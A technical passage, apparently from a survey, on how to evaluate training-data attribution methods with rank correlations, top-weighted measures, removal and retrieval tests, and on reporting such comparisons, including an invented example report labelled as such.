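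On CIFAR-10, the corrected LDS of TRAK from four subsets had a typical error of 3.2%, measured against the LDS from all 300 subsets. With 32 subsets, it was as accurate as the ordinary score with 96. These figures used all 40 seeds for each subset, so four subsets still required 160 trained models. The small error shows that the errors for different CIFAR-10 queries were nearly independent. For a single query, a ρ from four subsets has a standard error of about 0.58 when the two rankings are unrelated, and almost all of that must have cancelled in the average. The errors would probably cancel less if the queries were all about a single topic.

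For their main tests, Vary and colleagues combined both corrections. They converted the unbiased Spearman average to a Pearson correlation, multiplied it by the ratio of the noise-corrected to the ordinary Pearson average, and converted the result back to a Spearman correlation. The combined estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased, but it worked well in their experiments.

### What the corrections cannot repair

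All the noise corrections assume that the method's scores and the retrained outputs use independent seeds. Shared seeds can raise even the uncorrected score, and dividing by the smaller, corrected variance inflates it further. For old results with only one seed per subset, an evaluator also needs an estimate of λ from another source to apply the correction.

The correction removes shrinkage but also increases sampling error. This does little harm when λ is around 3, but single deletions can have a λ of 100 or more. At λ = 100 with two seeds, the shrinkage factor is 0.14. A test on 50 examples would have a standard error of about 0.14 before the correction and about 1 after it, making the corrected estimate useless. Such a test needs many more retrainings or larger removals.

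A corrected LDS also measures agreement with retraining results averaged over seeds. If someone deletes data and retrains only once, the result will be noisy, and the method will predict it less well than the corrected score suggests.

Statistical corrections can't fix errors in the design of the test or remove the limit that interactions between training examples place on the LDS. If the subsets keep half of the data but the user wants to know about deleting 1%, more seeds make the estimate more precise, but it still measures the effect of removing half the data. More seeds also don't correct for test queries that don't resemble the ones the user cares about.

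## Measures that look at the most influential examples

When the other examples far outnumber them, the most influential examples hardly affect a rank correlation, even after it is corrected for noise. But someone who plans to read only the first 200 examples in a ranking needs to know how well the method chose those 200. Several of the measures below come from research on search engines, where users also care most about the first few results.

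### Top-k overlap and recall

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked examples that two rankings have in common. If A_k and B_k are the two sets of k examples, then

overlap = |A_k ∩ B_k| / k

When the rankings are unrelated, each example in A_k has probability k/n of also being in B_k, so the expected overlap is k/n. An overlap of 0.30 is therefore no better than chance for the top 3 of 10 examples, but 300 times the chance level for the top 1,000 of a million.

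Recall at k applies when the evaluator knows which m examples are relevant, for instance because somebody planted them. It is the share of those m examples that appear in the method's top k, and its chance level is also k/n. If the relevant examples are the reference's own top k, recall equals overlap.

Measuring the overlap between two rankings' top k examples requires choosing k, and influence scores usually fall so gradually that there is no natural cutoff. The order within the top k also doesn't affect the score. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, object that two lists get a perfect score even if one has the same top items in reverse order.

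Ties matter when they straddle the cut-off. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* gives a rule that avoids breaking them arbitrarily. If a tied group occupies places t to b, and k falls inside the group, each member counts as a fraction of an example:

(k − t + 1) / (b − t + 1)

We can compute the average overlap over all ways of breaking the ties by multiplying each example's fractions in the two rankings, adding up the products and dividing by k. Suppose k is 100 and a sparse method gives positive scores to 54 of a million examples and zero to the rest. The 999,946 examples with zero scores share the remaining 46 places, so each counts as about 0.00005 of an example.

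### Measures that give more weight to the top

The top-down correlation, which Iman and Conover proposed in 1987, replaces each rank i with a Savage score:

Sᵢ = 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n

For ten examples, the first two scores are 2.93 and 1.93, and the last two are 0.21 and 0.10. Swapping first and second place therefore matters much more than swapping ninth and tenth. The coefficient is Pearson's correlation between the two columns of Savage scores. Without ties it simplifies to a formula that WaveMetrics, a software company, gives in its documentation:

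r_TD = (Σ S_A · S_B − n) / (n − S₁)

S_A and S_B are an example's scores in the two rankings. The user has no parameter to choose, but ties can distort the result. WaveMetrics tells users to repeat the rank of tied items, as in 1, 2, 2, 4, while Theers's *tdcc* documents an R function that ignores ties. Repeating ranks gives tied examples too high a Savage score. In a large training set, a method that sorted the top 1% correctly and tied everything else would get about 3.7 from the short formula, though a correlation cannot exceed 1. Evaluators can avoid this by giving tied examples the average Savage score of the positions they share and using Pearson's full formula.

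The average-precision (AP) correlation of Yilmaz and colleagues is a variant of Kendall's τ that compares each example only with those above it. Let C(i) be the number of examples above place i in the method's list that the reference also ranks above the example at place i. Then

τ_AP = (2/(n − 1)) · Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n. Errors near the top cost more because C(i) is divided by a smaller number there. If errors are spread evenly over the list, the AP correlation equals Kendall's τ on average, so a lower value suggests that the errors are concentrated near the top.

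Kendall's τ can be high even when two rankings disagree about the top items, as Yilmaz and colleagues show with results from TREC 8, a public evaluation of search engines. They compared the full ranking of the engines with one that would require assessors to judge only each engine's first result. Kendall's τ was 0.733 overall and 0.955 among the ten worst engines, but −0.378 among the ten best, so the second ranking reversed most pairs of the best engines. The AP correlation, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was lower, at 0.609.

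AP correlation has no weight to set, but the user must specify which list is the reference, because swapping the lists changes the result. The original formula assumes no ties. According to *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, later researchers defined two versions for tied data, which correspond to tau-a and tau-b.

Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, instead gives every pair of examples a weight w. With estimates x and reference values y, and with sgn equal to 1, 0 or −1 for a positive, zero or negative difference, the coefficient is

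τ_w = Σ w · sgn(xᵢ − xⱼ) · sgn(yᵢ − yⱼ) / √( Σ w · sgn(xᵢ − xⱼ)² · Σ w · sgn(yᵢ − yⱼ)² )

Each sum runs over all pairs. A tied pair adds nothing to the numerator and shrinks the denominator, as in tau-b. The user chooses the weights and which ranking to compute them from. Vigna recommends weighting each pair by the sum of the reciprocals of the two examples' ranks, so the pair in first and fourth place has a weight of 1 + 1/4. Multiplying the reciprocals would give a swap between the first and last examples almost no weight. When neither ranking is a reference, Vigna computes the coefficient once with the ranks from each and averages the two results.

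Vigna developed this measure for a problem much like the one caused here by the bulk of examples. On a graph of about four million Wikipedia pages, two measures of a page's importance, the number of incoming links and PageRank, put nearly the same pages at the top. Yet their Kendall correlation was only 0.75, and among pages with one or two incoming links it was 0.31. With reciprocal weights, the correlation over all pages rose to 0.95. The result depends heavily on the choice of weights. The correlation was 0.76 with weights that fell logarithmically with rank, and 1.00 with weights that fell with the square of the rank.

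Rank-biased overlap (RBO) comes from Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*. It averages the top-d overlap over every depth d:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · (overlap at depth d)

The user of rank-biased overlap (RBO) chooses the persistence p, between 0 and 1. The average depth under RBO's weights is 1/(1 − p), so someone who expects to read about 500 examples could set p to 0.998. RBO also works for lists that are incomplete or share only some of their items, which helps if an evaluator has stored only each method's first thousand examples. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* describes three ways of handling ties. The version that averages over all ways of breaking them is meant for comparisons with a reference.

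### The same errors at the top and at the bottom

The following illustration has ten training examples, numbered by their place in the reference ranking. Two methods rank them as follows:

- Method A: 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 4, 10, 5, 9, 6
- Method B: 5, 2, 6, 1, 7, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10

Method A ranks the top three examples correctly, and its order for the other seven has a Spearman correlation of zero with the reference. Method B makes the same errors counted from the other end of the ranking, so it ranks the last three correctly and its order for the first seven has a correlation of zero.

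| Measure | Method A | Method B | Unrelated rankings, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| AP correlation | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

For Method A, C(i)/(i − 1) is 1 at places 2 to 5 and at place 7. At places 6, 8, 9 and 10 it is 3/5, 4/7, 7/8 and 5/9. These nine values add up to 7.60, so the AP correlation is 2 · 7.60/9 − 1 = 0.69.

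Method B's RBO of 0.73 looks respectable but is close to the chance level. For two complete rankings of n examples, unrelated orders give an average RBO of

(1 − pⁿ) / (n(1 − p))

With ten examples and p = 0.9, the expected rank-biased overlap between two random rankings is 0.65, because any two orderings share most of their top eight or nine examples. In a large training set, this chance level is close to zero unless p is extremely close to 1.

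### A million examples

Putting more weight on the top of the ranking may still not be enough when the remaining examples are numerous. For example, a method might perfectly sort the 10,000 most influential of a million examples and order the rest at random.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.02 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.03 |
| AP correlation | 0.06 |
| Top-down correlation | 0.22 |
| Weighted τ, reciprocal weights | 0.68 |
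| RBO, p = 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Top-10,000 overlap | 1.00 |

The AP correlation is barely higher than Kendall's τ because it averages over all places in the list, and 99% of the places are in the bulk. Yilmaz and colleagues designed it for rankings of about a hundred search engines. The weighted τ also depends on the size of the training set. It would be 0.53 instead of 0.68 if the method had sorted the top 100 of 10,000 examples, which is the same 1%.

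These measures emphasize only one end of a ranking. In a signed ranking, the most harmful examples are at the bottom, where a top-weighted measure gives them almost no weight. An evaluator can compute the measure once from each end, or rank the examples by absolute value and check the signs separately.

### How much the top tenths overlap between seeds

K and Søgaard reported top-k overlap alongside the correlations in their study of how strongly influence scores depend on the training run. They used the top tenth of the training examples because users usually care most about highly influential ones. The next table compares scores from different starting parameters on the handwritten letters of CoMNIST. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%.

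| Scores | Pearson | Spearman | Overlap of the top tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO retraining | 0.008 | 0.004 | 11.6% |
| Influence functions | 0.000 | 0.004 | 26.8% |
| TracIn | 0.791 | 0.937 | 63.0% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.617 | 0.909 | 63.4% |
| GradCos | 0.963 | 0.824 | 34.6% |

GradCos has the highest Pearson correlation and a high Spearman correlation, but about two thirds of its top-ranked examples change when the starting parameters change. The task has only two classes, which may explain this. Suppose GradCos scores all training examples with the query's label near one value and all the others near another. Pearson's correlation between two runs would then be close to 1 even if the order within each class were random, while Spearman's correlation would be 0.75 and the overlap 20%. The actual values are somewhat higher, so GradCos probably orders the examples within a class with only a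 little consistency.

Influence functions show the opposite pattern, with correlations near zero and an overlap well above chance. This could happen if the same examples get large scores in every run but the signs of those scores change between runs. The runs would appear unrelated from the rank correlation alone.

Noise in the reference lowers top-k overlap too. If effects and errors are normally distributed and the noise-to-signal ratio λ is 1, even the top tenth ranked by exact expected influence would share only about 47% of its examples with the top tenth from a single noisy retraining. At λ = 100 the overlap would be about 13%. Noise lowers the overlap much less when a few effects are far larger than the noise. In the earlier example with a Spearman ceiling of 0.17, the overlap for the most helpful half percent of examples would be almost 1.

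An evaluator needs a reference value for every example, not just a sample of 50, to know which examples belong in the reference's top k, so these comparisons mostly use small datasets. Removal tests and retrieval tests evaluate the top of a ranking without such a reference.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

In a removal test, the evaluator deletes the training examples a method ranks highest for a query, retrains the model and measures how much the loss on the query rises. A larger rise means the method was better at finding examples that reduce that loss.

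Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) used this test in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*. Their models add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They compared eight methods on 22 datasets with four software packages. For each of 100 queries, they removed between 0.1% and 2% of the training data in five steps and retrained the model after each step.

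Leave-one-out (LOO) retraining, the usual reference, did only slightly better than removing examples at random. LeafRefit did best on the 13 datasets small enough for every method. It deletes an example and recalculates the trees' outputs but keeps their branching rules. BoostIn, an adaptation of TracIn, did almost as well and was far faster. LOO scores also had low Spearman and Pearson correlations with the scores of every other method.

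Brophy and colleagues then removed the examples one at a time. The first removal raised the loss most when LOO chose the example, because LOO measures the effect of a single deletion exactly. But removing LOO's top two examples raised the loss less, on average, than removing only the first. Deleting even one example can change the branching rules, and these changes don't add up from one deletion to the next. LeafRefit ignores changes to the rules, so its scores mostly reflect how the trees group each training example with the query. When the researchers recalculated the scores after every deletion, LOO improved, but BoostIn and LeafRefit still overtook it.

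All of these methods would have scored low on rank correlation with LOO, although they were better than LOO at finding groups of influential examples. The LOO values were correct, but they measured the effect of deleting one example at a time. These results are for tree ensembles, and the same explanation may not apply to neural networks, where single deletions can be a poor guide for a different reason, the training seed.

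How the methods compared also depended on whether the researchers deleted the top-ranked examples or changed their labels. LeafRefit was the best in both cases, but BoostIn fell behind methods based on similarity between examples when the labels were changed.

Removal tests have drawbacks. A test with 100 queries and five removal sizes takes 500 retrainings for each method, and the retrained models can't be reused for another method, as the models trained for the LDS can. The result of removing a set of examples also doesn't depend on how the method ranked them within the set. A small rise in loss is ambiguous, because the method may have picked the wrong examples or the remaining data may contain substitutes for the right ones.

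### Finding known sources

A retrieval test starts from examples that the evaluator knows to be the source of a behavior and checks whether the method ranks them highly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) for this purpose. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value or a rule for sorting objects into queues. The model could have learned these facts only from the fine-tuning documents.

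When N documents teach a fact, recall at N is the share of them that the method ranks in its top N. With 50 facts and no other documents, a random ranking would average 2%. Yu and colleagues varied one property of the data at a time. When N rose from 1 to 50 in the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding documents that copied the query's format but described an irrelevant function reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. No gradient-based method scored above 0.32 on the sorting rules.

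Much of this failure came from how the methods computed scores. A method usually averages over all the words in a document, but only a few of them carry the fact. The usual training loss also gives almost no gradient for words that the model already predicts confidently:

∇(usual loss) = (1 − p) · ∇(negative log-odds)

Yu and colleagues switched to the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct word, and averaged only the ten highest word scores in each document. In one setting with distracting documents, Grad-Dot's recall rose from 0.01 to 1.00. Across six methods, the two changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

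They also ran a removal test on an existing fact-tracing dataset. Removing the largest number of documents lowered the model's factual accuracy by 40% with TRAK after the change of loss, compared with 8% before, and by 46% with EK-FAC after both changes, compared with 30% before. The changes therefore helped the methods find documents that the model depends on, as well as documents that state a fact.

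A method can fail the retrieval test because it correctly estimates the effect of deleting a single document. When several documents teach the same fact, their leave-one-out (LOO) effects can all be near zero, since the others still teach the fact after one is deleted, but the benchmark counts every one of them as a source.

A method can also achieve high recall without using the model. BM25, which matches words between the query and the documents, did well throughout CATT because the invented function names and rule attributes are distinctive. High recall is evidence of influence estimation only if simple text matching does badly on the same queries.

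### Agreement with retraining or usefulness for a task

Researchers disagree about whether influence-estimation methods should aim to agree with retraining. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue for judging methods by practical tasks. Even the LDS needs hundreds of retrainings, which is infeasible for large language models, and they consider LOO comparisons insufficient for measuring a method's usefulness in applications. Their benchmark covers choosing training data, filtering out toxic examples and tracing facts to their sources.

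In the data-selection task, each method chose documents for a short stage of further training of a one-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the average accuracy on seven tests when this stage started from an early point in the model's training and when it started from a later one.

| Selection method | From step 10,000 | From step 30,000 | Compute, relative to random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
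| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| GradCos | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES, a small model trained to predict influence | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| Classifier for educational value | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

GradCos did about as well as BM25 but took 11 times the compute. The classifier, which doesn't estimate influence, was best from the later starting point. The differences are small. In a separate fine-tuning test, three random selections gave scores between 59.4 and 60.9 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, so a gap of half a point between two methods may be due to chance.

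For toxicity filtering, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones and measured how highly each method ranked the unsafe examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With the language model Pythia-1B, LESS scored 0.704. Its score fell to 0.515 when the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, which resemble unsafe examples in style. The score of Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, fell only from 0.782 to 0.766.

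Influence estimates did better at tracing facts once the researchers removed the advantage of word matching. They replaced names in the documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the model learned a false fact. With Pythia-1B, recall at 50 was 0.493 for GradCos, an influence estimate, and 0.305 for BM25, which matches words. Comparing the model's internal representations gave 0.376. With the larger Llama3.1-8B, that method scored 0.625, almost the same as GradCos at 0.626.

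Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, make a more general argument for usefulness. They point out that the data which helped a model most in the past may not help it most in the future. A document may have taught the model a skill, so that similar documents would now add little. Another may have contributed nothing because the model was not yet ready to learn from it. Even a perfect ranking of past influence could therefore be a poor guide to what to train on next.

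Matlin and colleagues propose using influence scores to find general properties of useful data, then testing those properties on new data against selection methods that need less compute. Both approaches should get the same total compute, including what was used to calculate the influence scores. They report no experiments and accept that their position is wrong if the other methods perform better.

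Judging methods by task performance makes sense when the user's goal is the task itself. A developer who wants a better model should use the educational-value classifier if it works best, even if its scores have nothing to do with influence. But because a method can do well on a task without measuring influence, task performance can't replace retraining as a test of influence. A classifier can flag toxic text that had no effect on the model, which wouldn't help someone investigating why the model produced a particular answer.

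Task results also depend on choices outside the method. Jiao and colleagues added randomness to the selection of training data to make it more diverse, and found that too much or too little could push an influence method from better than random selection to worse. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, by contrast, argues that because retraining results vary between runs, agreement with them does not guarantee better retrieval. Neither result shows that one kind of test is better in general, because the two kinds measure different properties of the same scores.

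### When many weak examples act together

All top-weighted measures assume that examples below the top matter little, which is false when influence is spread thinly over much of the data.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training examples each lower the loss on a query by 1 unit, the other 9,900 each lower it by 0.05, and these effects add up. A method that scores the first 100 exactly and gives zero to the rest has a top-100 overlap of 1. But if one data supplier contributed 2,000 of the weak examples, that supplier's data lowers the loss by 100 units, as much as all the strong examples together, and the method would estimate its effect as zero. The LDS would not reveal this error either, because every subset of a given size contains nearly the same number of weak examples. To detect it, an evaluator would have to remove the supplier's data, retrain, and compare the size of the change in loss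 with the method's prediction.

Matlin and colleagues describe a case in which dropping only the top-ranked documents was not enough to make a model much less toxic. Researchers had used EK-FAC to find the documents that made a small language model produce toxic text. Dropping the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but also made the model 21% worse at predicting text.

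The result is consistent with influence being spread over many documents, but documents may also have been the wrong unit to rank. Their scores combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and isolated outliers in harmless text. When the researchers instead suppressed learning from about 2% of individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Even a perfect top-k overlap for documents would not have identified those tokens.

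## How to report a comparison

A rank correlation, a top-k overlap and a removal test can each favor a different method, so readers need to know which measure an evaluator used and under what conditions. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) note in *quanda* that researchers have developed their tests independently, with different assumptions and implementation details, and that the results are often not comparable. Many of these details are software defaults that authors don't mention.

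### What current tools and papers disclose

*dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source library of the same name for developing and benchmarking attribution methods. According to the *Benchmark Functions* page of its documentation, the default settings for the LDS are 100 random halves of the training set and one trained model per half. Seed noise lowers the score more with one seed than with the usual five. At the noise level that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, TRAK's five-seed score of 0.271 would fall to about 0.17 with one seed. If a paper reports only that the LDS was computed with dattri, readers can't tell whether the score used one seed or five.

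By default, dattri also sets no random seed, so two evaluators who run the same code get different subsets. It does save the list of examples in each subset, which authors can publish. For each query, it returns Spearman's ρ and a p-value for the hypothesis that this one correlation is zero. These p-values can't be combined into a confidence interval for the average correlation, because all the queries share the same retrained models. For LOO retraining, dattri trains one model per deletion and computes Pearson's r instead of Spearman's ρ, so its LOO correlation and its LDS differ in both retraining design and correlation coefficient.

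The quanda toolkit has ready-made LDS benchmarks for four combinations of model and dataset, including ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The caveats in quanda's *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)* are all about computing resources. Users have to download 100 subset models as well as the main one, should compute these models' outputs once and reuse them, and can train new models in parallel. The worked example prints a single score without an interval, although quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* warns that noise dominates the retraining reference in practical deep learning. Users can't measure that noise with the ready-made benchmarks, which contain only one model per subset. Bareeva and colleagues designed the toolkit to compute scores from a single model, so a TRAK score from quanda is not comparable with a published one that averages over 20 models.

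Bergson is a third library, developed mainly at the research organisation EleutherAI. EleutherAI's model description *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state* reports an LDS of 0.468 ± 0.015 for EK-FAC and 0.476 ± 0.015 for SOURCE. It gives the training recipe, the 481 queries, the five seeds and the subset fraction of one half, but not the number of subsets or the meaning of "±". The standard deviation of the correlations for single queries is 0.33 if 0.015 is a standard error across queries, and 0.17 if it is half the width of a 95% interval across queries. If 0.015 comes from resampling subsets, we can infer little from it about how much the queries differ.

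EleutherAI analyzed a model with seed 1004, which is also one of the five seeds in the reference. This overlap may have raised the scores slightly, and recomputing them without that seed would show by how much. Vary and colleagues, who followed the same recipe with 400 subsets, add that the output is the negative loss, all subsets use the same seeds, and the EK-FAC scores cover 48 layers with a damping term of 10⁻⁸. Their LDS of 0.464 is close to EleutherAI's, even though they averaged the scores of ten models, which normally raises the LDS, and EleutherAI used one. Some other difference between the two evaluations may have offset the gain.

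*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different LDS of 0.257 ± 0.015 for EK-FAC, also on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText. The "±" is a 95% interval from resampling the 400 retrained models. The batch size was 64 instead of 8, and there were 50 queries instead of 481. The paper doesn't give the subset fraction or state whether the retrained models share a seed with the model being analyzed. The seed matters for interpreting the LDS of 0.983 in the same table for MAGIC, which differentiates through one training run. If the retrained models repeat that run's seed and batches, 0.983 measures how well MAGIC predicts changes to that run, and the score against models trained with new seeds could be much lower.

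| Detail | dattri, defaults | quanda, ready-made benchmarks | EleutherAI, 0.468 | Quirke and colleagues, 0.257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsets | 100 | 100 | Not given | 400 retrained models |
| Subset fraction | 0.5 | Not given | 0.5 | Not given |
| Seeds per subset | 1 | 1 | 5 | Not given |
| Queries | Chosen by the user | Not given | 481 | 50 |
| Uncertainty | A p-value for each query | None | ±0.015, undefined | 95% interval over retrained models |

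Readers can't assume that each model was trained on half the data. In EleutherAI's *bergson-smollm2-lds-8k*, another collection of retrained GPT-2 models, each model was trained on all but 1% of the data. If effects are additive, the choice of subset contributes about 1/25 as much variance as it does with random halves. A noise-to-signal ratio of 0.39 would become about 10, and the correlation ceiling for one seed would fall from 0.85 to 0.30.

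Published files can make up for an incomplete description. EleutherAI released the scores of SOURCE and EK-FAC, the retrained models and the LDS of every query. The gap of 0.008 between the two methods is smaller than either margin of error, but anyone can use these files to compute a paired interval for the gap and check whether it excludes zero.

### A specimen report

In the following invented comparison, two methods, A and B, score the training examples of a small text classifier. The first table describes the experiment.

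| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which method better ranks training examples by how much removing each one would raise the loss on a query? |
| Reference | LOO retraining from scratch, averaged over 50 seeds, with the same seed for the full and reduced models |
| Training examples | A random 400 of the 2,000, drawn before computing any scores |
| Queries | A random 100 from the test set |
| Ranking | Signed, most helpful first |
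| Ties | Average ranks. Method B gives half of the examples a score of exactly zero |
| Subsets | For the LDS, 100 random halves with five seeds each. The output is the negative loss |
| Scores | Averages over five models, with seeds that the reference does not use |
| Settings | The developers' defaults for both methods |
| Ceiling | 0.80 for single deletions, 0.96 for the LDS |
| Trainings | 20,050 for single deletions, 500 for subsets, 5 for the scores |

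To estimate the ceiling for single deletions, the evaluator splits the 50 seeds into two halves, averages the LOO effects within each half, and correlates the two sets of averages. If this correlation is s, the ceiling for the full reference is

ceiling = √( 2s / (1 + s) )

The formula follows from the earlier attenuation formulas, because each half has twice the noise variance of the full average. Here s is 0.47, so the formula gives 0.80. It is exact for Pearson's correlation and approximate for Spearman's.

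The second table gives the results. To compute the intervals, the evaluator resamples queries and training examples together, or queries and subsets for the LDS, and computes both methods' scores on each draw.

| Measure | Method A | Method B | A minus B (95% interval) | Chance level | Limit set by seed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman, single deletions | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.14 (0.10 to 0.18) | 0 | 0.80 |
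| Range of the middle 80% of queries | 0.28 to 0.56 | 0.06 to 0.50 | | | |
| Top-20 overlap | 0.20 | 0.55 | −0.35 (−0.41 to −0.29) | 0.05 | At least 0.70 |
| LDS | 0.38 | 0.55 | −0.17 (−0.23 to −0.11) | 0 | 0.96 |
| Scale factor | 6.1 | 1.3 | | | |

The limit for the top-20 overlap comes from the same split of the seeds. The two halves of the reference share 70% of their top 20, and a perfect method would share at least that much with the full reference, which is less noisy.

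The scale factor is the slope of a line fitted to the reference values as a function of the scores, and the value reported here is the median over queries. Multiplying the scores by this factor gives the best estimate of the change in loss, so correctly scaled scores would have a factor of 1. Seed noise in the reference makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it.

The text of the report could then read:

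> Method A ranks the 400 examples better as a whole. Its Spearman correlation with the LOO effects is higher on average and on 83 of the 100 queries. Breaking Method B's ties at random would lower its correlation from 0.28 to 0.26, so Method A would still rank better. Method A is therefore the better choice for judging which of two ordinary examples helped a query more, although most such pairs differ very little. Method B is better at finding the most helpful examples. On average, 11 of its top 20 are also in the reference's top 20, compared with 4 for Method A, so it is the better choice for someone who plans to read 20 examples per query. Its summed scores also predict more accurately how models trained on random halves of the data will compare. Method A's scores are about six times too small and need rescaling before use as amounts of loss. We did not test the most harmful examples separately,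 and we did not test deleting chosen groups or using larger models.

The LDS is also a Spearman correlation, but it favors Method B because examples with large effects dominate the sums. An evaluator who wants a single main number should choose the measure that fits the intended use before seeing the results. Otherwise the developers of either method could pick a measure afterwards that favors their own.

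### Two plots

The first plot shows the estimated scores on the horizontal axis and the reference values on the vertical axis, with one point per training example and a dashed line where the two are equal. Vertical error bars show the standard error over the 50 seeds. Each method needs a separate panel for each query, so the evaluator might show only the queries at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of correlation. Choosing queries by this rule prevents the evaluator from showing only those that look best.

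The error bars show how much of the ranking can be distinguished from noise. In the specimen, for example, 110 of the 400 effects for the median query might be more than two standard errors from zero, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The remaining 290 examples would roughly correspond to the bulk, and a method loses little by ordering them wrongly. Method B's panel would show a vertical stripe of points at a score of zero, and Method A's would show a cloud of points much steeper than the dashed line.

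Before computing the standard errors, the evaluator should subtract each seed's average effect. This removes the shift that every point gets from sharing a full model. Vary and colleagues do the equivalent for GPT-2.

The second plot is a histogram of the per-query correlations for each method, on a common axis that marks zero and the ceiling. With 400 examples, sampling error alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.05. Method B's correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.17, so the method or the reference must work much better for some queries than for others. Plotting each query's correlation against its own ceiling helps show which of the two is responsible. The reference is probably too noisy if the low correlations belong to queries with low ceilings, but if they belong to queries with high ceilings, the method is failing on those queries.

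### A version for a small budget

A team that can't run 20,000 trainings can start with models that others have already retrained. Collections of these are available from Vary and colleagues, EleutherAI, quanda and dattri. The team can use them to run a full LDS comparison with intervals, but the result applies to those models and datasets and may not carry over to the team's own.

Suppose the team wants to test its own model and can afford 32 retrainings, which it spends on random halves rather than single deletions. It then has to choose the number of seeds per subset, R. With N retrainings and a noise-to-signal ratio of λ, the expected gap between two methods divided by its standard error is proportional to

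√( N / (R + λ) )

This is largest when R is 1, whatever the value of λ. One seed per subset is therefore best for finding which method scores higher, even though both scores will be too low. The formula assumes that λ is the same for all queries. If λ varies a lot, noise can reverse the order of the methods, as in the earlier example with two kinds of queries.

A reasonable plan is to train one model on each of 24 random halves and a second model on 8 of them. The second models serve only to estimate λ. With so few subsets, the team should correct for the bias of Spearman's ρ and use a jackknife for the interval. A short report of such a test, again with invented numbers, could read:

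> We trained one model on each of 24 random halves of the data and computed the LDS on 200 random queries. Method A scored 0.33 and Method B scored 0.41, a difference of 0.08 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.14). From eight repeated trainings, we estimate a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.4, so seed noise lowers both scores by about 15%. We did not measure top-k overlap or the accuracy of individual scores.

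The width of this interval is realistic if errors correlate at 0.05 between queries and at 0.8 between the two methods. A test of this size could not show whether a difference of 0.03 is real.

With fewer than ten retrainings, a removal test is more informative than a correlation. Quirke and colleagues used one on a 7-billion-parameter language model that they had fine-tuned mainly on biosecurity texts. They used MAGIC to score individual tokens for their effect on a whole biosecurity test, then retrained the model without the top 10%. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. They describe this as a 21-fold increase, but the ratio is unstable because 0.003 is close to zero. If another random selection had raised the loss by 0.006, the ratio would have been about 10. The difference of 0.059 is safer to report.

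To compare two methods this way, a team could retrain the model without the first method's top-ranked examples, without the second method's, and without a random set of the same size, using three seeds for each. The report should give the losses from all nine retrainings, since three seeds are too few for a reliable interval.

When a model is too large to retrain many times, a team can still run checks that don't require retraining the full model. Bergson's *Evaluation* offers a set of synthetic facts and measures whether a method retrieves the training texts that imply them. quanda includes a check that replaces the model's parameters with random ones and correlates the new scores with the original ones. The correlation should be close to zero, because the scores should depend on what the model has learned. The two checks work best together, because a method can do well on retrieval without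 using the model. BM25, for example, only matches words, so it would have a correlation of 1 in the randomization check. A team that runs only these checks can report that a method finds relevant texts and depends on the trained model, but not how well its ranking agrees with retraining.
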